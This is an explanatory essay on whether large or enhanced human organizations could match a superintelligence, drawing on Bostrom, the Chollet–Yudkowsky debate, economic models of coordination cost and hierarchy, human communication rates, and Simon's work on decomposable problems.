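# Coordination costs and whether large human organizations could substitute for superintelligence

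## What it would mean for an organization to match a superintelligence

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best human minds across nearly all cognitive fields. Most discussion of superintelligence concerns AI, but people already get past the limits of a single mind by forming companies, laboratories, universities and states, which do work that no member could do alone. Anyone who thinks humanity should never build a superintelligent AI can therefore ask how far human institutions could take its place. A *scaled organization* is a human institution or network that is much larger or better run than any today and contains no superintelligent AI. Its members might include *enhanced people*, who have raised their cognitive ability by genetic, medical or technical means. The main reason to doubt that such an organization would be enough is *coordination cost*, the time,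 effort and quality that a group loses because several minds share the work.

The standard definitions of superintelligence come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect that far surpasses the ablest people in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. It could be a computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue. He granted that companies and the scientific community perform tasks no individual can, but he excluded them because they are not intellects and do much worse than one brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

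### Bostrom's three forms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom was less strict. He kept a general definition much like the earlier one, which he concedes is vague, as Wilks (2019) noted in a critical lecture. But he also distinguished three forms a superintelligence could take, one of which is a collective.

The EA Forum wiki entry *Speed superintelligence*, which condenses the book, defines a speed superintelligence as one that does what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. For example, a copy of a human researcher running on a computer at a thousand times the normal rate would get through a year of thinking in about nine hours, and the outside world would seem very slow to it.

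A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind but thinks much better, according to the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*. The usual comparison is with animals. Humans can do things that chimpanzees cannot do at all, rather than just thinking chimpanzee thoughts faster.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, the system as a whole must vastly outstrip any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom's example is an imaginary planet, MegaEarth. If a Newton or an Einstein arises at least once in every 10 billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. That implies a population of about seven quadrillion, about a million times Earth's.

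*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives an example of how adding people differs from adding speed. A person who worked ten times faster than normal would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner. Ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one would, unless they found a clever way to complement each other.

No existing institution counts as a collective superintelligence, and Bostrom held that any present-day collective would need a very great degree of enhancement to become one. His definition requires general ability, so a firm that designs phones better than any individual has not shown that it excels at mathematics or diplomacy. He also compares a collective with the best cognitive systems of the early twenty-first century, including existing institutions, rather than with one person. Without that baseline the label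 would apply too easily, since almost any laboratory beats a lone researcher at something. He remarks that humanity today could already seem close to superintelligent by the standards of the Pleistocene.

Awkwardly, this baseline means that the same institution might earn the label today and lose it in 2100. That hardly matters for the question of substitution, which depends on how an organization's results compare with a superintelligence's.

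Bostrom also distinguishes *direct reach*, the tasks that a form of superintelligence does well by itself, from *indirect reach*, which includes whatever it could do after building something better suited. He thinks the three forms differ in direct reach but share the same indirect reach, because each could in time produce the others. A very capable human collective could most obviously gain speed or quality by building a machine that has them, but an organization meant to substitute for superintelligence has given up that option. It is left with its direct reach and whatever it can do to improve its own members.

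### Why the question matters

Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, called human brain power arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops. Every invention and theory so far has depended on human intellect. If he is right, a society that permanently gives up advanced AI keeps that limit, and how much it loses depends on how much brain power it can add by other means.

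The loss could be temporary or permanent. If human institutions would arrive at the same cures, materials and theories two centuries later, the delay would be terrible for the people who live and die in that time, but it would eventually end. The loss would be permanent if some results would never come. Someone who thinks superintelligent AI is very dangerous would probably accept a long delay to avoid it. A permanent loss is harder to accept, and how much harder depends on what people could never discover.

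### Three standards for a substitute

"Matching" a superintelligence can mean at least three things.

The most lenient standard is to reach the same results eventually. Without a deadline, this standard is almost meaningless, because a person with enough paper and patience can carry out by hand any procedure that a computer can run. In principle, humanity could work through a machine superintelligence's reasoning one step at a time, though this might take longer than the sun will last. The standard therefore needs a time limit, perhaps a few centuries, and institutions that survive that long without losing what they know.

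A stricter standard is comparable speed. This matters when something outside the organization, such as an epidemic, a war or a rival, determines how fast it must act. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, notes that no number of people working together will program an operating system in one minute, or play great chess at one second per move. Organizations are often slower than their own members. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates this with a shoplifter who takes chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee can react as fast as any individual, but the company as a whole contributes only the procedures and incentives it worked out months or years before. An organization can thus respond quickly to an emergency it has foreseen, but it has to work out its response to an unforeseen one at its usual pace.

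The remaining standard is to find results that no single person could find or grasp, and it has to be judged separately for breadth and depth. Organizations already do well on breadth. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, cites the essay *I, Pencil*, which describes the many separate skills that go into making one pencil. *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) makes a similar point about markets, bureaucracy and democracy, each of which draws on more human knowledge than anyone could comprehend. In these cases, the knowledge is spread across many people, each of whom understands only part of the whole.

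Depth would mean a single idea too complex for any one person to hold in mind. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, illustrates how a more capable mind's plans might look to a less capable one. Someone in 1517 who was shown the design of an air conditioner could not recognize it as a way to cool a house, because they would not know how temperature depends on pressure. But people in 2017 had much the same brains as people in 1517. Five centuries of accumulated knowledge and better institutions created that gap without a superintelligence.

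A human collective can produce things that no earlier person could have understood, but it is much less clear whether it can produce things that its own contemporaries can't understand. Yudkowsky doubts that corporations usually do. In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, he argues that because corporations consist of humans, other humans can generally understand what they are doing, unless the firm's researchers know of some secret phenomenon.

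### The pessimistic argument

The case against scaled organizations rests on four premises:

1. Joining many minds costs communication, and the cost grows with the number of people.
2. Some deep problems do not divide into parts that people can solve separately.
3. More people raise neither the speed of thought nor, by much, the ability of the best member.
4. Enhancing the members does not remove these limits.

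A scaled organization, however large, falls short of a superintelligence on problems that are deep, urgent or both. *Superintelligence 5* contains most of the reasoning for this conclusion. It compares making a system faster with adding minds to it, and finds that adding minds requires a divisible task, usually requires more communication, and cannot make any single unit as fast as the sped-up system. A comparably powerful fast mind could therefore do anything a collective can do, and do it at least as well. The paper considers one exception, the diversity of knowledge and approaches in a group, but sets it aside because a single fast mind could try varied approaches one after another.

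The premise that coordination limits large organizations holds only if the time each member spends communicating keeps rising with size until further members add little. A way of organizing that keeps this time small at any size would refute it. Computer engineers have such arrangements. A commenter under *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes databases that spread their contents over *n* machines, with directories to find each item. Total communication grows in proportion to *n* log *n*, so communication per machine grows only as log *n*. Each machine in a system of a million therefore communicates about twice as much as each machine in a system of a thousand. The commenter grants that finding an equivalent for tasks without this structure is hard. Refuting the premise would require human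 institutions that scale in the same way on research, not only on looking things up.

AISafety.info gives general relativity as an example of a problem that cannot be divided among many people. It argues that ten thousand average physicists who set out together to invent the theory would probably fail where Einstein succeeded. This is a thought experiment that nobody has run. The premise is also hard to refute because it concerns only *some* problems, so a crowd that reached one deep result piece by piece would not show that the other problems can be divided. A general method for splitting hard problems would refute it, as would a historical record in which supposedly indivisible problems keep turning out to be divisible. A reader of the AISafety.info article suspects that such a method exists, and that enough ordinary minds, organized cleverly enough, might emulate a greater mind and so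 reach its depth or even its speed. The reader gives no design for such an organization.

The claim about speed and the best member would fail if groups regularly finished a chain of dependent steps faster than their fastest member could, or beat their best member by a wide margin. It would also fail if a larger population contained a far better best member. If ability follows a bell curve, a one-in-ten-billion person stands about 6.4 standard deviations above the average, and a one-in-ten-quadrillion person about 8.2. This suggests that multiplying the population by a million would produce a million times as many people at Einstein's level but raise the best member by less than two standard deviations. The argument could still be wrong, because nobody has checked whether the bell curve holds that far out, and nobody knows how much two more standard deviations would matter at that level.

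Enhancement would make the last premise false in either of two cases. A technology could let people exchange thoughts far more quickly than speech does, which would directly reduce the burden of communication. Or enhancement could make a single member superintelligent, in which case the organization would hardly matter. An Alignment Forum wiki entry lists genetic engineering, cognition-enhancing drugs and brain-computer interfaces among the possible routes to superintelligence.

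An argument Yudkowsky made for another purpose suggests limits to the genetic route. In a species that reproduces sexually, if an adaptation needs ten parts and each is present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand has all ten. Evolution can hardly build on anything so rare, so complex mental machinery has to be nearly universal, and even Einstein had the standard human design. If so, selecting among existing genes would tune that design without adding much to it. The argument does not cover machinery that engineers might add from scratch.

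Even if all four premises hold, they do not show that an organization would fail every standard. High communication costs and ordinary thinking speed would make it slow. To show that it would *never* reach some result, the pessimist has to rely on problems that cannot be divided and that even its best member could not solve, however long they worked.

### Whether corporations are already superintelligent

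Some writers think human collectives are already superintelligent. *The other superintelligence*, a personal essay, says so flatly and cites the control that countries and cultures have over individuals through laws and norms. That control is evidence of power, but an institution can have great power over people without being good at discovering things.

Sebastian Benthall makes a fuller case in his LessWrong post on organizations. He defines an organization as a group of people who coordinate somehow, together with the information technology they use. Economists routinely model organizations as having preferences. Organizations are often far better than individuals at getting what they want, and they try to become smarter by hiring analysts, buying computers and funding AI research.

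Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, objected in conversation with Benthall that a superintelligence should be at least as good as humans at just about every skill, while no organization is the best at music, theorem proving, stock markets and novels all at once. He added that the brains in an organization have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could be the size of a warehouse. Benthall answered that only the skills relevant to an entity's goals should count, and that organizations own warehouses of computers too.

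The answer about skills seems to concede too much, since a chess program has every skill its goal requires and nobody concludes that it is broadly intelligent. The answer about warehouses is better, because a scaled organization may use ordinary computers as freely as it likes. But Benthall's clearest example of self-enhancement is paying for AI research, and an organization that has renounced superintelligent AI can do that only up to a point. It may well be true both that organizations "suffer from severe diminishing returns", as one commenter objected, and that "they rule the world anyway", as another replied.

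AI Impacts treat organizations more cautiously, as examples of superhuman intelligence that might teach us something about AI. They list several advantages of groups: many people can do more work than one, members teach each other and specialize, and they catch each other's errors or average out their guesses. They conclude from a preliminary look at the evidence that groups often outperform individuals of similar average intelligence, which is a much lower bar than outperforming the best human minds. They leave open the central question of whether there are tasks on which organizations can never be arbitrarily better than one person.

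Yudkowsky's entry on Arbital is the main statement of the opposing view. He goes through the properties that would make an AI formidable and asks which of them corporations have. He argues that corporations inherit general intelligence, a view of the big picture, and the ability to model and deceive other people from their members. They are strongly superhuman at work that many employees can do in parallel, such as designing an aircraft, but not at work like playing Go. He also lists ways to enlarge a single AI mind that aren't available to corporations.

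He thinks corporations fall furthest short on what he calls efficiency. An agent is *epistemically efficient* relative to humans if no human can predictably improve on its estimates, and *instrumentally efficient* if no human can see a better way to reach its goals. Corporations meet neither standard. Outsiders can often see a better strategy than the company's own, and a commenter on the AI Impacts page notes that a share price commonly rises as soon as a firm drops a mistake that investors had recognized for years. The reply was that efficiency is relative, so a corporation may be less efficient than the market and still more efficient than some weaker observer.

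This argument seems decisive against calling corporations superintelligences, but it is weaker against using organizations as substitutes for one. A research institute can make blunders that any outsider could spot and still find the cure. The objection is more serious in strategy, where an opponent can exploit such blunders.

Yudkowsky also complains that corporations show little interest in improving how they think. Very few run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on how projects will turn out, and he suspects this is because the forecasts would embarrass managers. If so, the problem is incentives, and an organization run better than today's could fix it.

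Much of the public debate over corporations and AI is about danger rather than ability. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that fears of ruthless AI are really capitalists' fears of their own reflection. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), agreed that companies and AIs may both pursue a goal while ignoring everything else people value, but denied that the likeness proves anything about AI. Fusion power plants resemble stars, but that doesn't mean nobody will ever build one. Likewise, a company's relentless pursuit of profit is not evidence of how well it would do at physics.

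### Chollet's claim and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an "intelligence explosion" is impossible. The philosopher Thorstad describes this hypothesis as one in which AI systems gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, which then grows faster and faster until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than their makers. Chollet objected that civilization solves problems, rather than any single brain, because most problem-solving ability lies in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, he wrote that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves".

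As evidence, he argued that people with extraordinary IQs do not gain extraordinary power or solve the major open problems. A gifted person 10,000 years ago had few words, no writing and little to work on, and so could not do what someone with a similar brain can do now. Civilization has also long been improving its own problem-solving without an intelligence explosion. He judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century. He also argued that whenever one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks, and that smarter parts are harder to coordinate.

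An organization could match a superintelligence either because the organization is very good or because the superintelligence is less impressive than people expected. Chollet argues for the latter. If he is right, giving up superintelligent AI would mean losing little, but the bottlenecks he describes would hold back an enlarged research institution too.

Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees also live in an environment that shapes and limits them, yet humans became far more capable. He also argued that the range of human talent does not limit how capable a system can be. In Go, a single program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed in three days of playing against itself what generations of players had learned through recorded games and teaching. He added that bottlenecks have not stopped the world economy from growing exponentially, because people find ways around them.

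The Go result is solid but narrow. The rules of Go are fixed and complete, and a program can play as many games as its hardware allows, whereas much of science has to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky allows for this in a thought experiment in which AI researchers' brains run a thousand times faster, with computers to work on but no new experiments in physics or biology. He supposes that AI progress might then be only fifty times faster. That number is a guess, but if it is right, 95 per cent of the extra speed is lost, and no human institution could keep up with the progress that remains.

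Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that science has recently advanced at only a steady pace, but he blames human bureaucracies "shooting themselves in the foot", which he would not expect of a single unified agent. If he is right, at least part of the shortfall comes from bad management, and people could recover it by running their institutions better. Chollet instead attributes the slowness to bottlenecks that arise in any large system, in which case reform would recover much less.

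## How the cost of communication grows with the number of people

Simple arithmetic gives some support to Chollet's claim that large systems are harder to coordinate. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each person has *n* − 1 colleagues and multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice. Five people form 10 pairs, fifty form 1,225, and a thousand form 499,500. Doubling the size of a large group roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

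### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system and wrote about it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). The book is famous for Brooks's law, which Wikipedia's *Brooks's law* quotes as "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks himself called the law an "outrageous oversimplification", but he gave three reasons for it.

Newcomers to a project have to learn things specific to it, and only the people already working on it can teach them, as Shape of Code's *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks’ law* (2014) explains. Effectiviology's *Brooks’ Law* quotes Brooks's example of adding six people to a late task that three people had begun. If each newcomer needed 20 hours of help a week at first, the six would use up all 120 weekly hours that the original three had. Brooks predicted that the product would be worse and arrive later than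 if the manager had kept just the three and pushed back the deadline.

The larger team also has more communicating to do, because going from three people to nine raises the number of pairs from 3 to 36. The Jargon File's *Brooks's Law* states that the expected benefit of splitting work among *N* programmers grows in proportion to *N*, but the effort of coordinating and merging their work grows with the square of *N*.

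Finally, some tasks do not divide at all. Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women a manager assigns to it.

Brooks's law concerns projects that are already late. An institution that plans for decades can wait while newcomers learn, so training is a smaller problem for it, as long as people don't leave as fast as they arrive. But waiting doesn't reduce the number of pairs of people who may need to communicate.

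### A forty-hour week

Suppose everyone in a group of *n* people works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that time communicating with each colleague. Each person then has 40 − 0.5(*n* − 1) hours left, and the whole group has *n*(40 − 0.5(*n* − 1)) productive hours.

| People | Hours each person spends on colleagues | Productive hours of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 355 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 610 |
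| 40 | 19.5 | 820 |
| 41 | 20 | 820 |
| 60 | 29.5 | 630 |
| 81 | 40 | 0 |

The total time left for work peaks at 820 hours a week, with 40 or 41 people. Someone who joins a group of *n* people brings 40 hours, but spends 0.5*n* of them in meetings with colleagues and takes up 0.5*n* hours of the colleagues' time, so the group gains 40 − *n* hours. The eleventh person adds 30 hours, the thirty-first adds 10 and the forty-first adds none. With 81 people, meetings take up all 40 hours of each person's week.

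The half-hour is an invented figure, but changing it only moves the peak. If each colleague took three minutes instead, the best size would be about 400 people, with roughly 8,000 productive hours. Cutting the time per colleague to a tenth thus allows a group ten times larger to do ten times as much work. At the peak, members still spend about half their time communicating with each other.

### What a hierarchy saves and what it loses

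Many companies employ far more than 400 people and still get work done, because most employees never talk to most of the others. *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1992), an economics working paper, treats designing a firm as deciding who may communicate with whom, since restricting access to some people lowers overall communication costs.

Organizations usually limit who communicates with whom by using a hierarchy. If each manager has seven direct subordinates, two levels of managers reach 49 workers and five levels reach 16,807. The five levels contain 2,801 managers, or one for every six workers, and that ratio hardly changes with more levels. Nobody has to deal regularly with more than eight people, seven below and one above, which takes four hours a week at half an hour each. The whole organization needs 19,607 links, whereas linking everyone to everyone would take about 192 million.

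So the first premise of the pessimistic argument needs correcting. Communication takes time and effort in any organization, but the amount per person need not rise with size. Hierarchies can keep it from rising, though information then travels more slowly and loses detail.

A message between workers in different branches may have to go up five links to the top and down five more. If managers meet their staff once a week, the message could take ten weeks to arrive. This delay grows more slowly than the workforce, because another level of managers multiplies the workforce by seven but adds only two links to the longest route.

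Lost detail is more worrying. A manager who hears from seven people and writes a summary as long as one of their reports passes on a seventh of what they reported. Four managers stand between a worker and the top manager, who receives 1/2,401 of what the workers reported. If the top manager condenses this sevenfold again to reach a decision, 1/16,807 of the original information is left.

Passing only summaries up a hierarchy sometimes does no harm. If the top manager wants to know how many spare parts the company owns, each manager can add up seven numbers and pass on the sum, and the total at the top is exact. This works because everyone knows beforehand what the top manager needs, but in research, people often don't know which details will matter.

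Suppose two workers in different main branches each know half of a solution, and neither half looks interesting alone. The top manager is the first person who could see both. If managers choose what to pass on at random, each half has one chance in 2,401 of reaching the top, and the chance that both do is about one in 5.8 million. Real managers choose better, but their judgement helps least with facts that seem unimportant. The workers might also meet at a conference, or the organization might create direct links between branches, though these take time like any other links. Delay only slows an organization down, but filtering could make it miss a result indefinitely, even though its staff know every part of it.

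### The economics of specialization

In the forty-hour example, output per person falls as soon as a second person joins. Someone working alone has 40 productive hours, while each member of the group of 40 has 20.5. The example leaves out the main reason to have colleagues, which is that people get better at their work by specializing.

Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, put both effects into one model. A team of *n* identical people divides the tasks equally, so a larger team means narrower specialists. In the simplest version, net output per member is

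*y* = *AH*<sup>γ</sup>*n*<sup>θ</sup> − *λn*<sup>β</sup>

The first term is the benefit of specialization, where *A* is technology, *H* is general knowledge, *γ* sets how strongly knowledge affects output, and *θ* sets how strongly team size does. The second term is the cost of coordination, where *λ* sets its level and *β* sets how fast it grows with team size. As long as *β* exceeds *θ*, the cost eventually catches up with the benefit, and the best team size is the one where another member would add as much cost as benefit.

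In the model, lowering coordination costs can increase the best team size more than proportionally. If θ = ½ and β = 1, halving *λ* makes the best team four times as large and doubles the output of each member. Nobody has measured these values for a research institute, so the example shows only how the model behaves.

Becker and Murphy offer the model as a correction to Adam Smith, who held that the size of the market limits specialization. If he were right, they argue, a large city would not have several pediatricians with nearly the same skills, because each would specialize in a different childhood disease. But parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, and would have to visit several such specialists. A historian who specialized in a period of only three years would know it extremely well, but would constantly have to consult historians of the years before and after. They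 also apply the argument to Smith's own example, the pin factory. England had several pin factories, which could have merged and divided the work more finely, but presumably the trouble of combining them outweighed the gain.

These examples are persuasive, but they aren't measurements, and Becker and Murphy concede that a defender of Smith could reinterpret them. Besides communication, their definition of coordination cost includes shirking and the disputes that arise when each specialist can hold up the rest. Trust and enforceable contracts reduce these problems, so a well-run organization could lower its coordination costs somewhat even if its members communicated no faster.

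The model also implies that teams should grow as knowledge does. Becker and Murphy report that probably no more than 15 per cent of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 per cent of American physicians in recent years. An institution trying to match a superintelligence would presumably expand knowledge much further and then have to coordinate even narrower specialists.

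Hierarchies can help with this too. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) considers organizations in which production workers learn to handle the common or easy problems and send the exceptional ones to managers who specialize in solving them. Suppose each worker meets ten problems a week and can solve nine of them. A specialist who can handle 50 problems a week could then serve 50 workers, and the workers wouldn't need to learn what the specialist knows. They also wouldn't need to report the nine problems they solved, so the specialist would avoid much of the filtering that a reporting hierarchy requires.

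Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of work on such models, reports that early empirical studies support many of the models' main implications. This is more encouraging for hospitals and repair firms than for research, because the model assumes that someone higher up knows the answer or can find it. At the frontier of a science, nobody knows the answer yet, and a worker may not even recognize which specialist to ask.

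### Why delay can limit size

A branch of economics studies delay in organizations. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, represents managers as processors of limited capacity. He judges a network by the number of processors it employs and the time between receiving information and carrying out a decision. Suppose a firm wants the total of 16,807 sales figures, and reading one figure takes a minute. One person would need about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. A hierarchy in which everyone adds up seven figures needs only 35 minutes, but that is still five rounds of seven minutes, because the person at the top has to wait for everyone below.

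In the published version of the 1992 working paper, Bolton and Dewatripont (1994) add that absorbing a colleague's message takes time, and that people absorb messages faster if they specialize in one type of information. Collaboration is worthwhile when specializing saves more time than communicating takes. They find that efficient networks are centralized and that people should delegate only when overloaded.

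Running a firm of a thousand people as ten divisions of a hundred may not avoid diseconomies of scale, even if separate firms of a hundred work well. Van Zandt and Radner (1999) explain why in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*. The firm in their model has to forecast the total demand from *n* sales offices. Each division can forecast its own part as quickly as a small firm would, but combining the forecasts takes more time, so the final decision uses older information. If the firm skips this step, the divisions are in effect separate firms.

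Van Zandt and Radner find that costs per office keep falling with size under some assumptions but eventually rise under others. A large firm can combine fresh figures from some offices with older figures from others, and it can use what it learns about one market to predict another. Random ups and downs in different markets also partly cancel out. In *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, Van Zandt lets lower levels make some decisions. He finds that this permits larger hierarchies but that size still has a limit, because in a large enough hierarchy the top office costs more than its work is worth. The best hierarchies are smaller when the environment changes faster.

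The evidence for this is thin. Van Zandt and Radner cite a 1994 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that linked information technology to smaller firms, even though computers might be expected to make large firms more common by reducing delay. They suggest that the technology may also have made the firms' surroundings change faster, which would make the remaining delay more harmful. That could be true, but it's an explanation after the fact.

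If the models are roughly right, delay is a bigger handicap in strategy than in science, because a rival's plans, unlike the laws of physics, might change in ten weeks.

### How fast people can tell each other things

All of these models assume that information takes time to pass between people. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found that human languages convey about 39 bits a second on average, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, the 17 languages in the study carry between 5 and 8 bits per syllable, and those that carry less make up for it with faster speech, so no language seems to avoid the limit.

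Ordinary conversation conveys even less. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to measure how predictable each word was from the words before it, in nearly 55,000 twelve-word stretches of English conversation. They estimated that conversation conveys about 13 bits a second. Their figure is lower because context makes many words easy to guess. The word "protein" is fairly rare, but it is unsurprising in a sentence about the benefits of eating fish. Speakers also spend some time managing the conversation. "Uh", "um" and "like" made up 6 per cent of the speech, and listeners said "yeah" or "mhm" every 23 seconds on average.

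Meetings are a narrow channel for information. At 13 bits a second, a half-hour meeting conveys about 23,000 bits, or three kilobytes. This figure is a poor measure of how useful the meeting was, since a single yes or no can be more useful than an hour of talk.

People can't take in information much faster by reading than by listening. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives a rate of 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, above which comprehension suffers. The advantage of writing is that many people can read the same text and skip parts of it. In a worldwide organization, many members would also be speaking a second language. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* found that second-language speakers produce fewer syllables a second and pack less information into each one, so they convey information more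 slowly than first-language speakers.

Communication may be limited by how fast people think rather than how fast they speak. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) discusses a survey by Zheng and Meister, who estimated that people doing many kinds of tasks produce only about 10 bits a second of information that affects the outcome. For a typist, this includes which key they press but not how hard they press it. Others contest this figure. If it is roughly right, even a direct link between brains would be of limited use, because people could not produce information fast enough to use its full capacity.

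### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Everything so far concerns knowledge that someone can state, such as a melting point, which one person can tell a thousand others in a few seconds and record in a handbook. *Tacit knowledge* is skill or judgement that a person has but cannot fully explain, such as a surgeon's touch or a chemist's sense that a reaction is going wrong. It has none of these advantages, because the expert often doesn't know which parts of the performance matter and so can't select what to say. The learner has to try, make mistakes and be corrected, which takes both people's time.

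An expert who trains two people at a time, for five years each, would train sixteen in a forty-year career, far too few for an organization of millions. But if everyone who finishes also trains two people at a time, while the first expert keeps teaching, one expert becomes three after five years and 81 after twenty. Tacit knowledge therefore slows an organization's growth more than it limits its eventual size. The greater danger is that the experts retire before anyone has learned from them.

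Facts can also take longer to pass on between people who share little background. Two virologists can settle a question in one sentence because each can guess most of what the other means, while a virologist and a statistician may need an afternoon. Specialization makes each of them better at their own work, but it also reduces the shared background that lets them communicate quickly.

### Replacing conversation

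Organizations can reduce how much their members need to communicate. A *standard*, such as an agreed screw thread, settles a question once for everybody. An *interface* specifies what one part of a project must supply to another, so neither team has to know how the other works. A *shared record*, such as a wiki or a code repository, lets people leave information for whoever needs it.

There is good evidence that this works, at least for some kinds of task. *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity* (Murić, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2019) studied about two million users of GitHub, where programmers share code, and 700,000 editors of Wikipedia. Collaborators on these sites may never communicate directly. Contributions per person rose with group size and then levelled off, and the same user did more on projects with more collaborators. If pairwise communication were the main constraint, each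 person should contribute less in a larger group.

However, the study covered only small groups, with at most 20 people per project on GitHub and 70 on Wikipedia, and it counted code uploads and edits rather than their value. People also choose which projects to join and how much to do there, so popular projects may simply attract more effort. The groups also still needed coordination. Murić and colleagues cite earlier work in which extra editors improved a Wikipedia article only if a small subset of them did the planning.

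Each substitute for talk has its own drawbacks. People have to negotiate a standard before they can use it, and it becomes harder to change as more people rely on it. This is fine for screw threads but a nuisance in a young science, where researchers may still be trying to discover the right units and categories.

Interfaces work only if someone knows where to divide the project, which is easy for modular problems and may be impossible for others. They also hide mistakes at the boundary between parts. In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software gave thruster data in pound-force seconds and another team's software read them as newton-seconds. Nobody caught the error in time because each team could do its own part without knowing much about the other's, as interfaces are meant to allow.

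Shared records take time to write, maintain and read. Suppose everyone in an organization writes one short note a week, and each note takes a minute to read. If everybody reads everything, the formula from the forty-hour example applies with a minute in place of half an hour. Total productive time then peaks at about 1,200 people and reaches zero at 2,401. These limits are about thirty times higher than those for meetings, but still far below the size of a scaled organization.

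Beyond that size, people have to search the records instead of reading them all, and searching works best for questions that somebody foresaw. The discussion under *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* points out that very large databases rely on indexes prepared in advance to answer queries quickly, which rules out some queries that a small database can answer by going through all its data. Records are easy to index for a question like "What is the boiling point of this compound?" but not for "Does anyone here know something that would change my mind about this theory?"

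Prices are perhaps the most successful substitute for communication. Becker and Murphy credit Friedrich Hayek with the insight that prices make specialists easier to coordinate. A manufacturer who sees the price of copper rise can use less of it without knowing why it became scarce. But research institutes can't rely on prices as much, because nobody knows what an unfinished idea is worth.

An organization can also avoid a conversation between two specialists by training one person in both fields. Becker and Murphy observe that more and more people take advanced degrees in both law and economics, but that joint degrees are less common in health economics because a medical degree takes a much greater investment than a law degree. A scientist who needed five such degrees to understand a problem would be middle-aged before starting work on it.

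## Why some problems cannot be divided among many minds

Whether a problem needs a scientist with five degrees depends on whether it splits along the boundaries between fields. A *decomposable problem*, such as adding up the sales of a thousand shops, splits into parts that people can solve separately and then combine easily. The pessimistic argument rests on the assumption that some hard problems are not decomposable. If they all were, a large enough organization could solve them by putting in the work of coordination.

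### Simon's watchmakers

The classic account of how complex things divide is *The Architecture of Complexity*, by the American social scientist Herbert Simon (1962). Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them, and they have to put down their work to answer. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora joins ten parts into a subassembly that holds together by itself, then joins ten of those into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

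Suppose there is a 1% chance that the phone rings while either man is adding a part. Tempus has to add 1,000 parts without a call, which happens about once in 23,000 attempts. Hora has to add only ten at a time and succeeds in nine attempts out of ten, though he needs 111 subassemblies for each watch. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long. A full count gives about 2,000, because Simon assumed five parts for each of Hora's attempts, and most of them succeed and use ten. At a minute per part, Hora finishes a watch in about 20 hours and Tempus in about 19 years of full-time work.

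Research is interrupted when people retire, change jobs or lose their funding. Someone else can still build on a proved theorem or a working instrument, but a half-formed idea is usually lost.

Simon also describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tried combinations blindly would need fifty billion billion attempts on average. If everyone on Earth tried a different combination every second, they would take about 200 years. But suppose the safe is defective, and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting. One person then needs about 500 attempts, or eight minutes, and ten people with a dial each need less than two minutes.

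Suppose one safe clicks when each dial is set correctly, and another gives no sign until every dial is right. People can divide the work of opening either safe, but dividing it helps far more with the first, because they can confirm one dial before they have set the others. In research, a successful experiment or a proved lemma can confirm part of a solution in the same way. Some problems may provide no such confirmation until the whole solution is in place.

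Most real problems fall in between. Simon calls a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions among its parts are weak but not negligible. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behavior. His example is a well-insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, but differences between rooms last for days. After those first hours, one thermometer per room is enough to study the whole building.

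Near-decomposability lets specialists rely on each other's summaries. A bridge engineer needs to know the strength of steel, but not where its atoms are. Simon thought that such systems are common in nature because complex things form much faster from stable subassemblies. But he admitted that they might only seem common, because people fail to notice systems they cannot understand. If so, the record of science is a biased sample, containing mostly problems that people could divide. A superintelligence might have its greatest advantage on the problems they could not divide.

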